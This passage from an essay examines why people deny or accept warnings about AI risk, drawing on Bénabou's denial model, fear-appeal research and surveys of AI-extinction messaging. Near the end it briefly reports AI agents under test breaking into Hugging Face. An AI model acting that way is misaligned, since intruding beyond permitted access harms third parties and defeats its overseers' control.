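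The managers who bought second homes in 2005 probably didn't expect a crash, so those who later said they hadn't seen it coming were mostly being honest. They might still deserve blame, because it was their job to understand what they were selling. Some regulators have a weaker excuse. A 2008 inspector general's report, which Bénabou quotes in slides for a talk on *Groupthink*, found that a division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission knew of several potential red flags before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed but did not act to limit the risks.

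### The warning at Jackson Hole

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that finance might have become more dangerous. He argued that fund managers and bankers had an incentive to take risks that paid well in most years but could do enormous damage on the rare occasions when they went wrong. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the basic premise of Rajan's paper "largely misguided".

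Bénabou's model suggests why people might reject such a warning. Once they have staked their money or reputations on a boom, a warning spoils their hopes and may come too late to save them much. He calls their refusal to listen the "curse of Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Regulators may also refuse to listen when the boom has gone so far that a crash would ruin their reputations too. The Jackson Hole meeting was partly a tribute to Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve, so accepting Rajan's argument would have been awkward.

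Embarrassment in front of colleagues can't explain every rejected warning. Bénabou points out that Greenspan also ignored warnings from Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, and lists these among the warnings given in confidence.

But people can reject a correct warning for honest reasons. Rajan described a weakness in the system but didn't predict when or how it would fail. His critics could point to real benefits of financial innovation, and they had heard other warnings that came to nothing. To show they were in denial, one would need evidence that they had accepted equally weak arguments for good news. Rajan's warning is famous because he turned out to be right, and few people remember the economists who predicted crashes that didn't happen.

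Bénabou recommends that groups protect whistleblowers and appoint devil's advocates before bad news arrives, while members still want to hear the truth, because afterward they may all prefer to silence a dissenter.

### Who would gain from ignoring AI risk

The people with the most to gain from ignorance about AI are in a similar position to the bankers.

| Group | Possible gain from ignorance before the crash | Possible gain from ignorance about AI |
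| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff and investors | Bonuses and the value of their holdings | The same |
| Customers | Good returns on securities that seemed safe | Lower wage bills and useful tools, with less guilt |
| Regulators and politicians | Credit for a growing economy | The same |
| The general public | Confidence in rising house prices | Less dread, and for some people, confidence in their shares |

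Most members of the public, though, earn nothing by denying that AI is dangerous. A payroll clerk who decides that AGI is science fiction is at most spared some dread and perhaps a sense of duty. This could be enough, because denial in Bénabou's model depends on people caring about hope and dread and doesn't require a financial reward. He also expects denial about problems that one person has little power to affect, such as global warming.

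It is less clear that denial would spread from one member of the public to another. In the two-partner example, each partner's denial leaves the other worse off by 5, but the clerk is hardly worse off if her neighbor ignores AGI. The people whose denial could seriously harm her run AI companies and governments, so in Bénabou's model she would be more likely to adopt their attitude than her neighbor's.

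Yet the leaders of AI companies have warned about the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI has signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted heavy losses of office jobs. By contrast, in August 2007 Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG's Financial Products unit said he could not see any reasonable scenario in which it would lose even a dollar on its mortgage deals. If people take their beliefs from those at the top, as Bénabou suggests, the AI leaders' warnings should make the public more willing to face the risk.

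The warnings may persuade fewer people because the companies keep building more powerful systems. In Bénabou's model, someone who faces up to bad news stops working on the project. An AI executive who carries on might think that the danger is manageable, that a competitor would go ahead anyway, or that the profits are worth the risk to other people. None of these reasons requires denial, and if the reason is competition or profit, telling him more about the danger won't stop him. Outsiders could also reasonably suspect that a company calling its product dangerous is advertising the product's power.

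Researchers could run a test like Cheng and colleagues' on AI company employees, but it would mainly show what the employees think of their companies' prospects. If employees sold most of their shares whenever they could while telling the public to expect enormous growth, they might not believe their own forecasts. The test would be a poor measure of whether they expect human extinction, because no investment would protect them from it.

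Doubt is also easier to justify about AGI than it was about house prices. Housing booms had ended in crashes before, and Bénabou notes that the major players in 2008 had easy access to data on household debt, rising defaults and earlier real estate cycles. Dismissing the chance of a crash meant ignoring that history. Nobody has built AGI yet, so a person who doubts that it will be catastrophic may only be asking for evidence that doesn't exist.

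The comparison also relies on hindsight. The crash showed which traders were wrong in 2006, but no AGI catastrophe has happened. Calling AI skeptics deluded today assumes that the warnings will prove correct, which is what the skeptics dispute.

### Skeptics fear a different crash

Some AI skeptics use the same history to warn that investors are the ones in denial. They think AI investment is a bubble and that investors are ignoring signs that AI will not earn enough to repay what companies are spending on it.

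Bénabou's account of market manias gives this argument some support. He expects manias when there is a plausible story about a new era, when nobody will know for a long time what an asset is really worth, and when owners cannot easily sell. Technology startups are one of his examples. After bad news, an investor who keeps buying can expect to lose more if others keep buying too, because the extra supply will push the final price down further. This should make her more careful. But the lower price would also reduce the value of what she already owns, which makes the truth more painful to admit. If she already owns a lot compared with what she might still buy, the pain can outweigh the caution, and she keeps investing.

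Many investments in AI meet these conditions, but so would investments in a technology that turned out to be worth the money. The model helps identify markets where denial could spread, but it can't establish that investors in any of them are wrong.

As Bregman's railway comparison suggests, a financial bubble would not show that AI is harmless. High share prices also do not show that investors expect AGI, because AI companies could be worth a great deal even if their products only made office workers more productive.

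Investors with large holdings in AI have a financial reason to believe both that it will be very powerful and that it will be safe. Researchers could check whether they hold these beliefs by comparing them with people who know as much about AI but own no AI shares. If the investors were more confident about profits and less worried about the dangers, they might be deceiving themselves, or they might have bought the shares because they already held those views. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after they invested.

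## How people respond to frightening messages

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people think or do by describing a threat. Health campaigners have used fear appeals for decades, on subjects from flossing to drunk driving, and most public warnings about AI are fear appeals too. Some campaigners avoid them because they expect frightened people to deny the danger or stop listening. If they are right, a warning about AI could itself cause strategic ignorance. Psychologists have tested for this reaction many times, mostly with health messages, and it seems to be less common than these campaigners expect.

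### Controlling the danger or the fear

The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, predicts when a frightening message will work and when people will resist it. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that people first judge the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become frightened and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

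Someone who answers yes to both questions deals with the danger, which psychologists call danger control. Someone who answers no to either is still frightened and turns to fear control, which means dealing with the fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message exaggerates. The table applies the model to a payroll clerk who gets a leaflet about AI and her job.

| | She thinks retraining would help and she could do it | She thinks retraining wouldn't help or she couldn't do it |
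| --- | --- | --- |
| Software probably won't take her job | Ignores the leaflet | Ignores the leaflet |
| Software probably will take her job | Enrolls in a course | Throws the leaflet away, or decides it is hype |

Fear control includes both kinds of strategic ignorance. Throwing away a leaflet about the risk is information avoidance, and calling its warning hype is motivated disbelief. If Witte is right, strategic ignorance should be most common where people see a serious threat and no useful response. AGI fits this description better than automation does, because a clerk worried about automation can at least look up a training course.

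But people may do nothing simply because they see no useful response. If retraining wouldn't help, even a calm clerk would waste money by paying for a course. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who saw nothing he could do about AI, took no action but wasn't in denial.

The two explanations differ on how a frightening message should affect belief in the danger. If helpless people control their fear by denying the danger, the message should leave them less convinced of it than they would otherwise have been. If they see no point in acting, the message should leave them at least as convinced, but still inactive.

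The model is also hard to refute, because nobody knows in advance how much efficacy is enough to outweigh a given threat. A researcher can say that people's efficacy was high enough when they act on a message and too low when they don't.

### Fifty years of experiments

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 27,372 people in 248 samples. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The effect varied between messages, but on average the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended. This means a typical person who received it ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group.

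| Type of message | Average effect, in standard deviations | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said that the response works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Said neither | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommended doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommended doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stressed both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stressed severity only | 0.23 | 125 |

Fear appeals with efficacy statements had about twice the effect of those without them. But fear appeals without efficacy statements still worked, which contradicts the claim that they backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behavior or audience for which fear appeals reliably did more harm than good. They also found no support for predictions from terror management theory, which concerns how people defend themselves against thoughts of death.

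Frightening messages without efficacy statements still had a positive effect, though a smaller one than messages with them. This is evidence against widespread fear control, because if most people who lacked a sense of efficacy had reacted by denying the danger, the effect should have been negative. The result better fits the simpler explanation that people are less willing to act when nobody has told them it would work.

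Frightening messages can backfire with some people even when the average effect is positive. In an experiment by Leventhal and Watts (1966) that encouraged people to get a health check, the more frightening message made the 52 smokers much less likely to get one and had no effect on the 48 nonsmokers. The smokers had more reason to dread the result, so this looks like information avoidance, but it was one small experiment. Across 40 samples in which the message recommended some kind of check, such as cancer screening, frightening people made them more willing to get checked on average, with an effect of 0.35.

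The comparison between messages with and without efficacy statements is less certain than the overall result because it mostly relies on different experiments on different topics. Some researchers varied efficacy within one experiment, with mixed results. Wong and Cappella (2009), who studied smoking, found that a threat had no effect on intentions when the message offered little efficacy and a large effect (0.81) when it offered a lot. Wurtele and Maddux (1987), who studied exercise, found a very large effect with no efficacy message. Their groups had only 40 people each, compared with more than 270 in Wong and Cappella's.

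Making a message more frightening also seems to help only up to a point. In 21 samples where researchers could compare high with moderate levels of fear, the estimated difference in effect was close to zero, but too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Campaigners who already warn that AI could kill everyone may therefore gain little by describing how it could happen.

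Some psychologists dispute that fear appeals generally work. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reported negative effects in a meta-analysis, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes how Kok and others later reopened the dispute by arguing that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Part of the difficulty is that researchers often don't check whether their messages frighten anyone; only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of fear.

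The results may also not apply to messages about AGI. Smokers know how to respond to a warning about cancer even if the message doesn't tell them, and they have met people who quit. Someone who hears for the first time that AI might escape human control has no familiar response. A message about AGI without an efficacy statement may therefore make people feel more helpless than the health messages in the meta-analysis did.

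### Rejecting the problem because of the remedy

People may also reject a warning because they dislike the solutions proposed with it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that this helps explain why Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. In their view, Republicans are trying to avoid the regulations usually proposed to limit warming, and not necessarily the thought of a warmer planet.

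In one experiment, participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a proposed policy response. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise by at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through green technology, 55% did. Democrats believed the forecast equally in both versions.

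Liberals reacted similarly when the proposed remedy for violent home break-ins was looser gun laws. People who favored gun control were then more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

These experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, so the 22% and 55% may each come from only a few dozen Republicans. Readers can also infer something about the writer from the remedy a message proposes. A Republican who reads a forecast followed by a call for a new tax may suspect that the writer chose the forecast to justify the tax. Part of the effect may then be reasoned doubt about the source, so Campbell was a little too strict in saying that, logically, a proposed remedy should not affect whether someone believes in the problem.

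Solution aversion is a form of motivated disbelief, but it differs from disbelief caused by dread. People who reject a warning out of dread should find it easier to accept when it comes with any remedy that would work, while those who reject it out of solution aversion need a remedy they can agree with. A more effective version of the remedy they dislike could strengthen their disbelief. David Wood's explanation of the "AGI ostriches" is close to solution aversion, since he suggests that they cannot picture a harmless remedy.

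People sometimes accept that a problem is real even when they dislike the remedy. In a survey experiment on AI risk, Johanna Roniger found that Republicans rated the risk higher than others did but were less willing to support regulation, perhaps because they expected regulators to do the job badly.

Researchers could test for solution aversion on AI by giving people the same warning followed by different remedies. One group might read a proposal for a federal licensing agency, and another a proposal to make AI companies buy insurance against the harm they cause. If opponents of regulation believed the warning more often when it came with the insurance proposal, they would be judging the danger partly by the remedy. Campaigners would then have a reason to offer more than one remedy.

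### Gloomy messages about the climate

The same frightening message can help one goal and harm another. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging people to respond to climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, while a control group read a literary passage.

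Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share information on social media about reducing emissions. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull number-checking task, and the researchers paid for one real tree per completed page.

The gloomy message made participants 12.1% more willing to share information, the largest increase of the 11 methods. But participants who read it planted fewer trees. The closest result to a backfire was a drop in support for climate policies among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change, who are the people a campaigner would most want to persuade.

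Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the gloomy message may have made planting trees seem futile against such a large problem. That would fit the extended parallel process model, since the message raised the threat without offering a response. But the methods that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may just have run short of time. One of these methods, writing a letter for someone in a future generation to read, increased support for climate policies more than any other, so it seems unlikely to have made people feel helpless.

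When the researchers adjusted for the time each method took, five of the others increased tree planting, though some of the negative effects remained. So lack of time probably explains some of the reduction, and helplessness may explain some of the rest. The drop in policy support among skeptics is harder to explain by lack of time, because answering those questions took little effort. Skeptics may have disliked the policies already, or felt that the message was meant to manipulate them.

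Other effects were small. Making climate change seem closer strengthened belief the most, by 2.3 points out of 100. Average belief was already about 86, so it had little room to rise. Correcting people's mistaken ideas about what others think had no effect on beliefs, policy support or sharing, which is another reason to doubt that pluralistic ignorance is the main obstacle to action on climate change.

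### Frightening articles about AI

Experiments have so far found little sign that frightening messages about AI make people dismiss the danger, but most were small or had no control group. The most useful experiment is in Roniger's master's dissertation (University of Oxford, 2023 or 2024). She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing about AI risk, and the other three each read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it escaped control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

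The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low, an answer that should have become more common if the article had provoked denial. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect but did not reverse it.

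All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, and so were people who thought regulation would be effective. The hope article may have raised support by making regulation seem more likely to work.

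Support for a six-month pause on some AI development followed a different pattern. The fear article increased it most, and people who felt more hopeful supported it less. This makes sense, since someone who thinks researchers have the problem under control has less reason to want them to stop.

Roniger advises caution, saying she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles, such as how well she wrote them, could explain the results.

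Short arguments have had much weaker effects. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls in 2024 of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severely disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3%. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 15.

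The control among the eleven arguments was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It should not have worried anyone, yet two of the serious arguments did even less to raise people's estimates. Some of the changes after the other arguments were therefore probably noise, as people gave slightly different numbers when asked the same question twice. Participants also rated the control the third most compelling argument, perhaps because it is convincing about music.

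The people who lowered their estimates were not necessarily in denial. The least effective argument cited experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who had guessed 24% and trusts the experts should lower her estimate. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Those 21 may have welcomed an excuse not to worry, or they may have considered the counterarguments with an open mind.

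Whole articles and videos seem to affect people more than short arguments do. In 2023 a campaign group surveyed 500 American and Dutch residents before and after they read or watched a news item about AI risk, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate more than articles did.

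The group also asked participants to list three events that could cause human extinction. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up after the news item. This is weak evidence about their beliefs, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI will have it in mind. The survey had no control group, and participants could easily guess what it was about. The group did not check how long the effect lasted.

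*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar before-and-after survey at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

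The change was smaller than this suggests. Participants chose from seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average increase across both groups was about four points instead of six.

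People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This fits with people learning from the event, since newcomers had more to learn. But everyone surveyed had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a terrifying title, so the survey cannot show how people who avoid the subject would react.

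Surveys like these need a comparison group, because people's answers can change simply from answering twice. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a better design, in which every group answers questions before and after reading. Four of its reading packets differ in how human they make AI systems sound, and a fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, warns of severe risks to society. The researchers included the fifth to check whether one reading session can shift opinions at all.

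### From opinions to action

People who change their minds in a survey may not act on it. None of the completed AI experiments above measured whether participants took any action. Roniger came closest by asking her participants whether they would look for more information or talk about the risks within six months. Those who had read the fear or hope article were slightly more likely to say they would, but she didn't contact them again.

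Health researchers have the same problem. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference. In the 2015 meta-analysis, about 80% of the samples were measured on the same day as the message. The 27 samples measured more than two weeks later showed effects at least as large, but they came from different experiments, so this doesn't prove that a single message's effect lasts.

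Advice that seems practical can also fail. Environmental agencies often recommend telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that this did not change people's behavior.

Suppose a warning about AGI doubles the share of people who say they will write to their representative, from 10% to 20%, and one in 20 of those who say so actually writes. Out of every 1,000 readers, ten will write instead of five. A politician might notice that if millions read the warning, but an experimenter would need about 4,700 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Roniger had about 300 in each, and would have expected one or two letters from one group and three from the other. Current experiments on AI are therefore far too small to show whether frightening messages lead to this kind of action.

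### Giving people something to do

The evidence supports pairing a threat with a response that people can carry out, although most of it comes from health research. Ideally, the response is something a person can do once, since the meta-analysis found larger effects for one-time actions. A message to the payroll clerk might say that machines can do most of the core tasks in her occupation, that a local college teaches a course her union will pay for, and that she can reserve a place by Friday. General advice to "keep learning" would leave her to work out what to learn and when she had learned enough.

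Research on political messages about AI has reached similar conclusions. *UK Compass* tested five policy messages by asking people in Britain to rate their persuasiveness from moment to moment. The best ones named who should act, a concrete consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a plan did well at first, but people thought less of them on reflection. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. Such stories take away efficacy by implying that no response can prevent the harm.

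Giving readers something to do is different from reassuring them. If a message says that experts are working on AI safety, readers may feel better and do less. Roniger's results suggest this, since the more hopeful readers showed lower support for a pause. Roniger's mixed article, which described the threat and then promising efforts to reduce it, did not clearly increase support for regulation more than fear alone. It was not a full test of efficacy, because it didn't give readers a specific task.

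Campaigners will find it harder to honestly offer readers something useful to do about AGI than about automation. One letter is very unlikely to change a country's policy, and a campaigner who claims otherwise may lose readers' trust. She could truthfully say that representatives pay attention when many constituents write about the same bill, and tell readers which bill and how many people have written so far. That number would also show worried readers that they are not alone.

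A warning that convinces people but gives them no way to respond may only make them unhappy. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary objected that giving more people "a new nightmare to stress them out" should not count as successful outreach. Someone who had worked on the issue replied that being informed had sometimes caused him stress but had also led him to work he found meaningful, and that people have a right to know. Both may be right, since many people who hear the same warning will not find something to do about the danger, as he did.

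## Which risks, facts and messengers win attention

People who want the public to take AI risk seriously disagree about which risk to mention first. Some would start with harm to jobs and children, because people already care about these, and hope any laws that result will also guard against catastrophe. Others think anyone who fears extinction should say so. Both sides can cite polls and experiments, but hardly any of these measured whether a message led people to act.

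### A contest between 18 messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for starting with everyday harms. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so their argument is about tactics.

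Researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. A typical message came up about three times per person, each time alongside different messages. This method forces a choice even from respondents who would otherwise rate every message nine out of ten. If all the messages were equally compelling, each would be chosen as most compelling in a quarter of its appearances and as least compelling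 in another quarter.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which did well whatever their wording. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and people more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

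Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when the press covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The researchers admit that search data are volatile and don't predict whether people will stay involved.

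### What a ranking leaves out

A MaxDiff test ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them has an effect. Suppose 2% of people would write to their representative without reading anything, 6% after reading a message about jobs, and 5% after reading one about extinction. The extinction message could finish last even though it more than doubled the number of letters. It could also finish last if none of the 18 messages had any effect. Distinguishing these cases would require a control group, which the survey didn't have.

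Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI that had been a good therapist until the speaker began to doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Without it, mental health averaged about zero. Unlucky wording in one message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction got middling scores but beat those about inequality. This doesn't fit well with the claim that catastrophes are too abstract to move people, since such weapons could kill millions. Perhaps people can picture a bomb or a plague more easily than a machine that escapes control. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security at the time raised these scores.

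Respondents were also guessing what would move them, and such guesses can be far off. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy, while a control group read nothing. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org.

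In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, raised this by 6.7 points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one and about 3% did. The researchers could not match the signatures to the statements people had read. When they surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again roughly two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

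Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less likely to mobilize. But the drop of 3 to 3.5 points in willingness to sign a petition came from the optimistic and balanced statements, and reassuring people can be expected to make them less eager to protest. A campaigner who warns about jobs could more fairly conclude that one warning changes opinions for a while but has little effect on petition signing.

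Seismic's focus groups suggest why. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs might therefore persuade a payroll clerk to take an evening course but not to join a campaign for regulation. Worries about children may lead to politics more easily, because a parent who can take away a phone still can't change how a chatbot works.

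### Does the thought of death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. Two are exponential growth bias, which makes fast progress sound absurd, and the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people have little to relate the warnings to.

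The remaining reason Trippenbach and colleagues give would, if correct, be a clear case of strategic ignorance. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by holding on more tightly to their self-esteem and their worldview. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would then catch people's attention but make most of them dismiss the message. The researchers suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it", but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the theory applies to AI.

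A large replication had cast doubt on the theory's central effect six years before they wrote. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports on 21 American laboratories that repeated a 1994 experiment, in which Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. About half of the laboratories designed their own version, and the others took detailed advice from the original researchers. With more than 2,200 participants, neither set of laboratories found the effect. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

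Klein and colleagues don't claim this refutes the theory. The laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, and one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at such a time.

A narrower part of the theory has held up. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 22 laboratories in 11 countries ask people to write about either their own death or dental pain. Those who wrote about death then produced more death-related words in a puzzle, such as completing "coff" as "coffin", and the effect was stronger when they did the puzzle immediately. Writing about death can therefore put it in someone's mind for a few minutes. Neither replication tested whether people then reject a warning, and in the fear appeal research frightening messages persuaded people on average. People may rank extinction last because they find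 it unlikely or can't picture it, and there is much less reason to think they are avoiding the thought of death.

### The case for talking about extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) says in its communications strategy that it wants major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide", meaning the most advanced ones. It believes "nothing less than this" will stop future AI from destroying humanity.

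A campaign about jobs could win everything it asked for, such as retraining grants or a tax on robots, and still do nothing for this aim, because companies could go on building AGI. MIRI also observes that policymakers "deal mostly in compromise". Parties that disagree about a retraining budget can settle on a figure in between, and some workers will benefit. If MIRI is right about the danger, there is no similar halfway point between building an uncontrollable AI and not building one.

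Talk about jobs can also displace talk about extinction. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI* describes a senator quoting Sam Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The senator then supposed that Altman had been thinking of jobs. Altman didn't correct him and talked about the better jobs of the future. The essay criticizes "an insidious resistance to confronting the bare facts" and asks readers to voice their fears, including the fear that AI might kill everyone, to make others more comfortable doing the same. This would be a good remedy if pluralistic ignorance is what keeps people quiet.

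A page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, carries endorsements from former officials. One is from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He is skeptical that AI is on course to cause extinction, but he grants that this may be "a failure of imagination" and thinks the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. Endorsements are chosen because they are favorable, so they don't show how officials typically react, but Shanahan's shows that someone can doubt the forecast and still be willing to discuss the remedy.

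Trippenbach and colleagues think that everyday concerns about AI could lead to measures that regulators could later use against catastrophic risks. Outrage about chatbots and suicide, for example, might produce mandatory safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, because separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one agenda. They admit that a campaign could also stall after winning only parental controls for chatbots.

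The two sides disagree about the remedy at least as much as about psychology. Someone who thinks tests and audits would make AGI safer has good reason to lead with whatever gets those requirements passed. Someone who thinks only a halt would work has to persuade people about extinction eventually, even if that risk comes last in every ranking.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

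Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake images. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price quotes a *Nature* editorial that called such talk "fearmongering" and not constructive. He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the objection, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then judged what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they judged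 how likely and how serious each outcome would be, and in the third they answered all of these questions.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of immediate harms was inconsistent. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third experiment, the largest, found no such drop.

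The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The second experiment makes that conclusion less certain. Hoes herself is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

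People can also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas news coverage has limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites evidence that policymakers and the public did not neglect current harms as talk of extinction spread, and sometimes paid them more attention. This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive. Interest in everything about AI grew after ChatGPT appeared, so current harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction.

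Hoes and Gilardi's results help in interpreting Seismic's because they show that a theme can come last and still have an effect. Participants thought AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe than immediate harm, whichever headlines they had read, but the catastrophic headlines raised concern compared with no headlines.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. A research firm then found that people responded differently to this event than to warnings by AI executives.

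Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage as they hear it. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

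In the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like guesswork or fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals. Participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

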